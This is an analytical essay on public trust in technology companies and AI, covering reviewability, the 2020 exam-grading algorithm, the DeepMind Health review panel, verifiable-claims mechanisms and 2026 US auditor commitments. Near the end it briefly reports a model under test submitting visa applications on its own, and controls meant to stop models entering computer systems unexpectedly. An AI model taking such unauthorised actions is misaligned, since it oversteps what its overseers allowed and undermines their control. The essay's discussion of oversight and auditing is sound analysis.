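In the launch talk, James listed people's worries about technology, including privacy, hate speech, unfair algorithms and the automation of jobs, and said that "all these concerns are about power", specifically the power of a few corporations. James also worked at Doteveryone, a think tank whose survey of the British public found that people thought the internet had benefited them individually but harmed society. A satisfied customer can hold both views, which is another reason not to judge a company by its number of users.

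Some of James's examples involve other kinds of power. Domestic abusers use phones and connected devices to control their victims, and American courts have used biased software. Companies made the tools, but the abuser and the state hold the power over the people affected. James's diagnosis fits better where one supplier is hard to replace. In 2017 the NotPetya cyberattack disabled Nuance, a transcription service with a near monopoly, for long stretches, which delayed treatment in American hospitals. The hospitals suffered because they depended on one company, even though it had not deceived them.

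Cobbe's 2019 essay, *What if Uber Goes Under?*, is about this kind of dependence. Uber had just lost $5.24bn in three months. Most of that was a one-off cost of paying staff in shares when the company went public, but Uber had also lost money for years before that. Cobbe argues that the losses were deliberate, with investors subsidising fares so that Uber could drive out competitors and become a monopoly. Uber had already devastated the taxi trade in some American cities, and the Canadian town of Innisfil was paying it to provide public transport in place of buses. Elderly and disabled passengers might have little choice but Uber if the plan succeeded, and no service at all if it failed.

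Cobbe also cites Louisville, Kentucky, where Google laid broadband cables only two inches below the road surface. The cables came loose, and Google left the city when repairs looked unprofitable, so residents lost the service. Cobbe says the city had to clean up the mess, but in April 2019 Google agreed to pay Louisville $3.84m towards restoring the roads.

So far, Uber has neither gone under nor become a monopoly in the United States, where Lyft still competes with it, but Cobbe was right to treat both outcomes as risks. Uber made its first annual operating profit as a listed company in 2023, about $1.1bn, and made about $2.8bn in 2024. Depending on it is still a concern, because a profitable company can also raise its fares or leave a small town. A service may meet James's definition of trustworthiness and still be unwise to depend on if nothing could replace it. Cobbe therefore wants public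 authorities to consider alternatives before they adopt such services, and to be wary of letting companies influence the rules for markets they are trying to disrupt.

Naughton's 2019 essay adds that companies like Uber compete with regulators as well as with taxis. It follows the legal scholars Todd Henderson and Salem Churi, who argue that Uber really sells the information passengers need to trust a driver they don't know. Uber's five-star ratings serve the same purpose as the licences city officials give taxi drivers. Those officials answer to an elected government, whereas Uber designs its ratings itself, so a company's own checks on drivers can replace public ones.

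The essay's other example is Libra, a digital currency that Facebook proposed in 2019. An association of up to 100 organisations would run it, with Facebook as one member. Naughton thought this showed that Facebook knew people did not trust it. The design did not persuade Congress, where a senior Democrat called it "delusional" to think that people would trust Facebook with their money. The project never launched, and its backers sold its assets in 2022. Here distrust worked much as James says it does in a democracy. Politicians and regulators could obstruct the currency before anyone needed it, whereas Facebook's users began to distrust the social network only after they had come to depend on it.

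### Distrust without evidence

Distrust can also be mistaken. In early 2020 conspiracy theorists on social media claimed that 5G mobile networks had caused the Covid-19 outbreaks in Wuhan and on the cruise ship *Diamond Princess*. Radio waves cannot create or carry a virus, but that spring people in Britain set fire to dozens of phone masts.

In the 2020 booklet, Jennifer Daffron, who studies digital risk at Cambridge's business school, connects the theory with what she calls "forced dependence". The pandemic suddenly made people rely on home networks and online shops. Security failures and scams followed, and false stories about the virus spread online just when people most needed accurate information. Daffron contrasts this with the 2017 WannaCry attack, which locked computers in over 150 countries and cost the National Health Service £92m but, in her view, did not seriously damage trust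 in digital systems.

If that is right, people kept trusting digital systems after a real failure but lost trust in 5G masts because of an imaginary one. But Daffron's evidence that trust survived WannaCry is that people went on using digital systems. James warned against inferring trust from use, and hospitals could hardly have given up computers. The 5G theory is the better example, because people clearly distrusted the masts and were clearly wrong about them.

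Rory Finnin, a scholar of Ukrainian culture who helped to run the initiative's group on disinformation, suggests that such beliefs spread partly because they gratify people. Finnin defines disinformation as a deliberate attempt to gratify people by deceiving them. It can shock and amuse them and give them a feeling of belonging, so correcting the facts is not enough. Finnin's group promoted online games that expose players to a harmless form of manipulation so that they can resist it later. Finnin does not discuss 5G, but if people can enjoy distrust, they may adopt it without evidence. Finnin also argues that social networks invite users to circulate whatever confirms their biases, so social media companies can profit from distrust of another powerful industry.

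James's argument still holds in these cases, because a reason to check a company differs from a reason to believe an accusation against it. The power of mobile operators is a good reason to have independent scientists measure what their masts emit, but no reason to think the masts cause disease. Onavo's critics could cite its terms and conditions, and later internal documents, while people who blamed 5G had no comparable evidence. O'Neill applies the same standard in her lectures when she says growing mistrust would be reasonable if institutions were becoming less trustworthy, but that evidence of this is elusive.

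### Building trust in AI or limiting power

The disagreement continues in recent work on AI. In September 2025 the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, urged the British government to build public trust so that more people would adopt AI. Margetts and Mökander (2025), who helped write the proposals, summarise them in *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust*. They recommend that the government first make AI trustworthy, through safety testing and proportionate regulation, and also run a national programme of training and outreach to improve public attitudes.

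The testing and regulation would meet O'Neill's standard, but the outreach could raise trust whether or not the systems pass their tests. The institute supports its case with an Ipsos poll of 3,727 British adults, in which 56% of those who had never used AI saw it as a risk to society, compared with 26% of those who used it weekly. Experience may have reassured the weekly users, but people who already thought AI was risky may also have avoided it. The poll results are consistent with both explanations, but only the first suggests that getting people to use AI would change their minds.

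In *The Legal Life of Trust*, Angel criticises how governments now use the word "trust". In debates about privacy and social media, lawyers asked whether people could trust a company. "Trustworthy AI" instead refers to trust in the system itself, and audits and safety benchmarks measure its performance. Angel argues that this shift hides the power of the companies behind the system and treats people as vulnerable only to technical errors, when they may also face monopoly or political manipulation.

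Angel wants to keep the concept of trust and have lawyers use it again to examine institutions and their incentives, then look beyond individual companies to the wider system that lets AI develop and spread. This extends Naughton's argument about Onavo, since a different owner might face the same incentives. But she does not specify in the extended abstract which laws would address systemic power, and regulators would still need technical tests to find faulty systems.

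The anthology *Trust Issues* (2025), by Amrute, Caplan and colleagues, points out that AI systems often have to prove useful only to the institutions that deploy them, not trustworthy to the people they affect. Neither better tests nor a publicity campaign would solve this problem. To save time, a court may adopt software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The defendants may distrust it, with good reason, but they cannot choose another court.

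## The ideas applied to AI systems

Defendants who cannot choose another court are still better off if somebody can examine its software and correct the mistakes. In the Trust & Technology Initiative's 2020 booklet, Singh proposes making that examination possible through what he calls reviewability. An organisation that uses an algorithmic system would keep records of everything from the decision to commission it to its effects on people. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) sets out the full proposal.

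### Reviewability

The idea comes from English administrative law, which governs decisions by public bodies. When someone challenges such a decision, the court usually examines whether the official reached it properly, rather than whether the outcome was right. Officials must consider all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant, must not hand the decision over entirely to someone else, and must avoid even the appearance of bias. They have no general duty to give reasons, so judges are used to reviewing decisions without a full account of the official's thinking. Cobbe and colleagues argue that reviewers can treat machine learning the same way.

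For example, a reviewer may want to know whether a model relied on irrelevant information. The reviewer can check which factors the designers chose, what data they trained the model on and what data staff entered for the decision, without knowing how the model combined them. This works less well when one factor stands in for another. A model that uses postcodes may in effect use ethnicity without ever receiving it, and a list of inputs would not reveal that. To detect this, the reviewer would also need to compare results for different groups.

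The framework divides the life of a system into four stages.

| Stage | Steps | Examples of records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commissioning | Problem definition, impact assessment, procurement | Why the organisation wants the system; minutes of meetings; expected risks; contracts with suppliers |
| Model building | Data collection, pre-processing, training, testing | Where the data came from; options the developers rejected; test results and the definition of success |
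| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | Staff training; inputs and outputs; what the human user did; how the organisation acted on the decision |
| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | Who examined the system and why; what they found; what the organisation released, and to whom |

Records of use have to show what staff actually did, because daily practice often departs from the manual.

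Much other research is about making models explainable. Cobbe and colleagues accept that this helps engineers, but they point out that many problems start outside the model, in its purpose or its designers' assumptions. Explanations also leave it to the public to understand and challenge a system they often had no choice about.

Their example is an American program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black people were more than twice as likely as white people to have been rated medium or high risk. The developers replied that the program was fair because black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. When two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect program cannot be fair in both senses. For example, a program might be fair in the developers' sense because 60% of people it rates high risk and 10%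 of people it rates low risk reoffend, whichever group they belong to. If half of one group reoffends, the program must rate 80 in every 100 members high risk, including 32 of the 50 who will not reoffend. If a fifth of the other group reoffends, it must rate only 20 in 100 high risk, including 8 of the 80 who will not. Explaining one defendant's score would not reveal this choice between two kinds of fairness, but a record of how the developers defined fairness would let others see the choice and dispute it.

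Singh presents reviewability as a response to "information (and power) asymmetries" between those who use algorithmic systems and those who oversee them or are affected by them. Records reduce the information asymmetry by letting a regulator learn what the organisation already knew, but they reduce the power asymmetry only if the regulator can then impose a penalty or a remedy. Singh acknowledges that transparency is not enough by itself, and the 2021 paper adds that reviewability provides no information about business models, so it would not answer Naughton's questions about ownership. Singh's group also works on "rights engineering", designing systems so that people can use their legal rights, such as the right to see their personal data. This gives individuals some power, but Singh says that companies' compliance is patchy and the process can be cumbersome.

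### The exam grades of 2020

Singh's essay opens with the students who protested in the summer of 2020 against grades from an algorithm, but does not analyse the grades. The British government had cancelled that year's exams in England because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers to estimate each student's grade and to rank the students in each subject. A statistical model calculated how many of each grade a school should receive, mainly from its results in the previous three years, and assigned them in the order of the ranking. Students in very small classes kept their teachers' estimates. At A-level, which decides university places, the model lowered nearly 40% of the teachers' grades. Four days after the results came out, Ofqual abandoned the model and let students have their teachers' grades where those were higher.

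The model was simple enough to explain. The best student in a class might learn that the model could not award the top grade because nobody at the school had earned it in that subject for three years. That explanation would be accurate, but it would not address the student's complaint that other people's results should not have counted at all.

A reviewer following the framework would start with the commissioning. The education secretary had told Ofqual to keep the spread of grades similar to earlier years, so the model protected the national pattern at the expense of unusual students. The reviewer would then look at the testing. Ofqual tried the model on the 2019 exams, but teachers had not ranked students that year, so Ofqual ranked them by their actual results. The test therefore could not measure how much harm a teacher's mistaken ranking would do. Records of use would need to cover how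 each school produced its rankings, and records of consequences would show who gained from the exception for small classes, which are more common in private schools.

Reviewability would have been a good way to locate these problems, but it might not have prevented them. Ofqual published a technical report of more than 300 pages on results day, when universities were already turning students down. The Royal Statistical Society had offered two statisticians as advisers months earlier, but they would not accept the confidentiality agreement Ofqual wanted. The students won because ministers feared public anger, rather than because a reviewer had read the records and ordered a remedy.

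### O'Neill's case against audit

A 300-page report that arrives too late resembles the transparency O'Neill criticised in 2002. In the excerpts that the Trust & Technology Initiative reprinted, she argues that detailed audit often damages the work it is meant to improve. Police officers had to spend so much effort preparing each case that they brought fewer criminals to court. Record-keeping left doctors less time for patients. Regulators chose performance indicators that were easy to measure, and institutions worked towards them, which gave schools a reason to pick the exam board with the easiest papers. These systems were supposed to serve the public, but O'Neill says that in practice professionals had to answer to regulators, government departments and funders.

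She also thinks that a flood of unsorted information confuses people, and that openness may even encourage deception. For example, employers who know that others will read their references may write bland ones.

O'Neill proposes "intelligent accountability" instead, in which institutions would have some freedom to govern themselves in a way that suits their work, within a framework of financial and other reporting. They would give an account of their successes and failures to independent people with enough time and experience to judge the evidence, and would not have to reduce everything to standard indicators.

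Reviewability deals best with the problem of too much information. Cobbe and colleagues warn that an excess can hide what matters, and they reject recording everything. Records should be accurate, proportionate, comprehensible and relevant to whoever will judge them. A court deciding who is liable for an injury needs different records from a manager checking company policy.

The paper discusses less fully how record-keeping and reviews can distort people's work. It covers the cost of storage and the risk to people's privacy, but not the hours staff would spend on records or how they might behave when they expect a review. If a social worker has to justify every departure from the software's recommendation but not every agreement with it, agreeing becomes the safer choice, and the human check on the software weakens. Automatic logs would reduce paperwork but would not remove that incentive.

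Deception is an even harder problem, because the organisation under review produces most of the records. Logs made at the time are harder to fake than a summary written afterwards, and they can expose a false public claim, as Facebook's internal documents did in the Onavo case. But Cobbe and colleagues mostly leave the question of how to verify the records to further research.

Reviewability therefore meets only part of O'Neill's standard. It would give independent judges better evidence but does not provide the judges, whereas administrative law has courts that can overturn a decision. The 2021 paper extends the law's approach to private companies but not its standards, so outside areas such as discrimination and data protection, a reviewer might have excellent records but no agreed rule to apply.

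### The DeepMind Health reviewers

DeepMind Health was the medical arm of DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. It expected suspicion about Google's access to health data, so it invited nine public figures to act as independent reviewers. Huppert chaired them and describes the experience in the Trust & Technology Initiative's 2020 booklet. The idea was essentially O'Neill's, since the company would demonstrate that it was trustworthy and hope that deserved trust would follow.

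The reviewers had unusual freedom. They signed no confidentiality agreement, could see anything except confidential patient data, and had a budget to commission their own investigations. Their only real obligation was to publish an annual report, which the company could not edit.

In their first year they looked at Streams, an app that helped doctors at the Royal Free Hospital in London identify acute kidney injury sooner. They hired a security firm to examine everything from the code to the data centre, and published its full report, including a few minor failings. Huppert asked Microsoft's health division whether it would do the same, and it replied that it didn't need to because it knew its software was secure. Huppert would rather trust a company that admits to small failings than one that claims without proof to have none.

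The reviewers also asked lawyers whether DeepMind had more control over the hospital's data than the law allowed. The lawyers concluded that it had not broken the law, but this did not settle whether patients had been treated fairly. Huppert says that the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, later took the same view and found serious failings at the hospital. In 2017 the commissioner ruled against the Royal Free, which had passed on the records of about 1.6 million patients without properly informing them.

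After about two and a half years, DeepMind Health was closed in a reorganisation. Its research returned to DeepMind and its products went to Google Health, but neither kept the panel of reviewers or anything equivalent. Huppert credits the panel with better clinical evidence and more patient involvement, but concludes that it made some progress towards demonstrating trustworthiness without succeeding.

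He gives several reasons. Journalists had seen so many sanitised reports that they took any criticism as a hint of something worse. The panel had too little time and too low a profile for people to get used to its work. It was also unclear why the public should accept that nine people chosen by the company represented it, which is O'Neill's problem of who checks the auditors. Finally, the reviewers were free to publish because they had signed no confidentiality agreements. Alphabet therefore could not tell them about confidential matters, so they knew least about the level of the business where ownership mattered most.

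In November 2018, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google. Julia Powles, a legal scholar who had co-written a critical study of the Royal Free agreement, called the move "trust demolition" and said DeepMind had promised never to connect patients' data to Google. DeepMind replied that the hospitals still controlled the data. The reviewers could criticise such a move but could not stop it. They came closer to intelligent accountability than most company advisers do, but their role ended when the company they were judging reorganised.

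### Ten mechanisms for checking claims

A more lasting arrangement would need checks that many companies use and outsiders can understand. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) proposes ten checks. The Trust & Technology Initiative publicised the report in April 2020 but did not write it. The report's 59 authors came from universities, institutes and companies such as OpenAI and Google, but they included Kroeger and Adrian Weller, a member of the initiative's steering committee.

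The report starts from the weakness of ethical principles, which are not binding and which outsiders can seldom check. Aircraft passengers rely on laws, engineering standards and institutions that investigate crashes, rather than on a manufacturer's advertised commitment to safety. Brundage and colleagues therefore want AI companies to make verifiable claims, meaning statements that could be false and that people can test against evidence. This resembles O'Neill's demand for claims that people can trace and check, and the report adds practical ways to do so.

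| Group | Mechanism | An example from 2025–2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Institutions | Third-party auditing | Six companies agreed in December 2026 to hire external auditors |
| Institutions | Red teaming, in which testers try to misuse a system | OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 |
| Institutions | Bounties for finding bias and safety flaws | Anthropic offered up to $25,000 in 2025 for ways around its safeguards |
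| Institutions | Sharing of AI incidents | A US government task force told companies in October 2026 to report incidents |
| Software | Audit trails | The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay |
| Software | Interpretability, the study of how models work inside | Anthropic examined the inner workings of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025 |
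| Software | Privacy-preserving machine learning | Google released VaultGemma in 2025, a model trained to limit what it can reveal about its data |
| Hardware | Secure hardware for machine learning | Nvidia sells AI chips that can shield a customer's data from the data centre's operator |
| Hardware | Precise measurement of computing power | Since August 2025, EU rules have required many developers to document the computing power used in training |
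| Hardware | Computing power for academics | Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer opened to researchers in 2025 |

All ten therefore exist in some form, although one example of each does not show that they are common. In several of them, the company still decides what to test and publish. The report had already stated that some important claims cannot be verified, and that governments and standards bodies must also give developers reasons to act in the public interest.

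Incident reporting shows why companies may need outside pressure. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the US task force first acted after a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman. The task force then told AI companies to report such behaviour (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). These reports to the government help officials, but other developers and the public learn from them only if someone passes them on.

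### Outside auditors

In 2020 Brundage and colleagues recommended only a task force to study how outside audits might work and who would pay for them. On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic would each hire an external auditor by 31 December. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, each company will also form an internal team to monitor its models' safety. The companies must also announce by 31 December how they will introduce controls to stop models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways". Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

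The dates put into effect an accord that the companies signed with President Trump in September. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That summary is a little harsh now that outside auditors have a start date, though Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they have no finishing date.

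In DeepMind's experiment, Huppert's panel had to publish a report every year, but none of the five published commitments requires a company to publish what its auditor finds. The auditors may also start work a month before the minimum standards are in place, and the companies will set those standards themselves. An auditor with full access could still find serious faults and persuade a company to fix them. But people outside the company would have little evidence of that, and so little reason to trust the company more.

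### Looking 5 to 15 years ahead

These audits examine systems that companies have built or are building. Jess Whittlestone and Avin, both then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argued in the Trust & Technology Initiative's 2020 booklet that researchers should start earlier. Research on the effects of AI had split into two camps. One studied current harms, such as biased algorithms, and tended to react after something had gone wrong. The other studied the risks of human-level AI, which were too abstract to guide many decisions at the time.

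Whittlestone and Avin related this to the Collingridge dilemma. The effects of a technology are hard to predict while it is new, and by the time they are clear, it is often too late to change them. They proposed looking 5 to 15 years ahead, a period near enough for researchers to reason from current trends but early enough that the effects would not yet be entrenched. Their examples included language models used to run fake online personas, accidents in infrastructure that depends on machine learning, and the concentration of power in technology companies.

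Counted from 2020, that period runs from 2025 to 2035, so it has already begun. A model that submits visa applications would have been a hypothetical scenario for such a study in 2020, but officials had to respond to a real incident in 2026. Many researchers now expect human-level AI, which the essay treats as a separate and distant subject, before 2035. The gap between the two camps has largely closed because AI advanced quickly, not because researchers filled it.

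The case for looking ahead depends on finding the time when people know enough to act and can still change the outcome, however many years away that is. That time is now probably much less than five years away, which worsens a practical problem the essay raised. Whittlestone and Avin wanted studies that combined deep technical knowledge with the views of many different groups, and said that no existing method did both well. Such studies take time to organise, and the systems they examine may be out of date before the studies finish.
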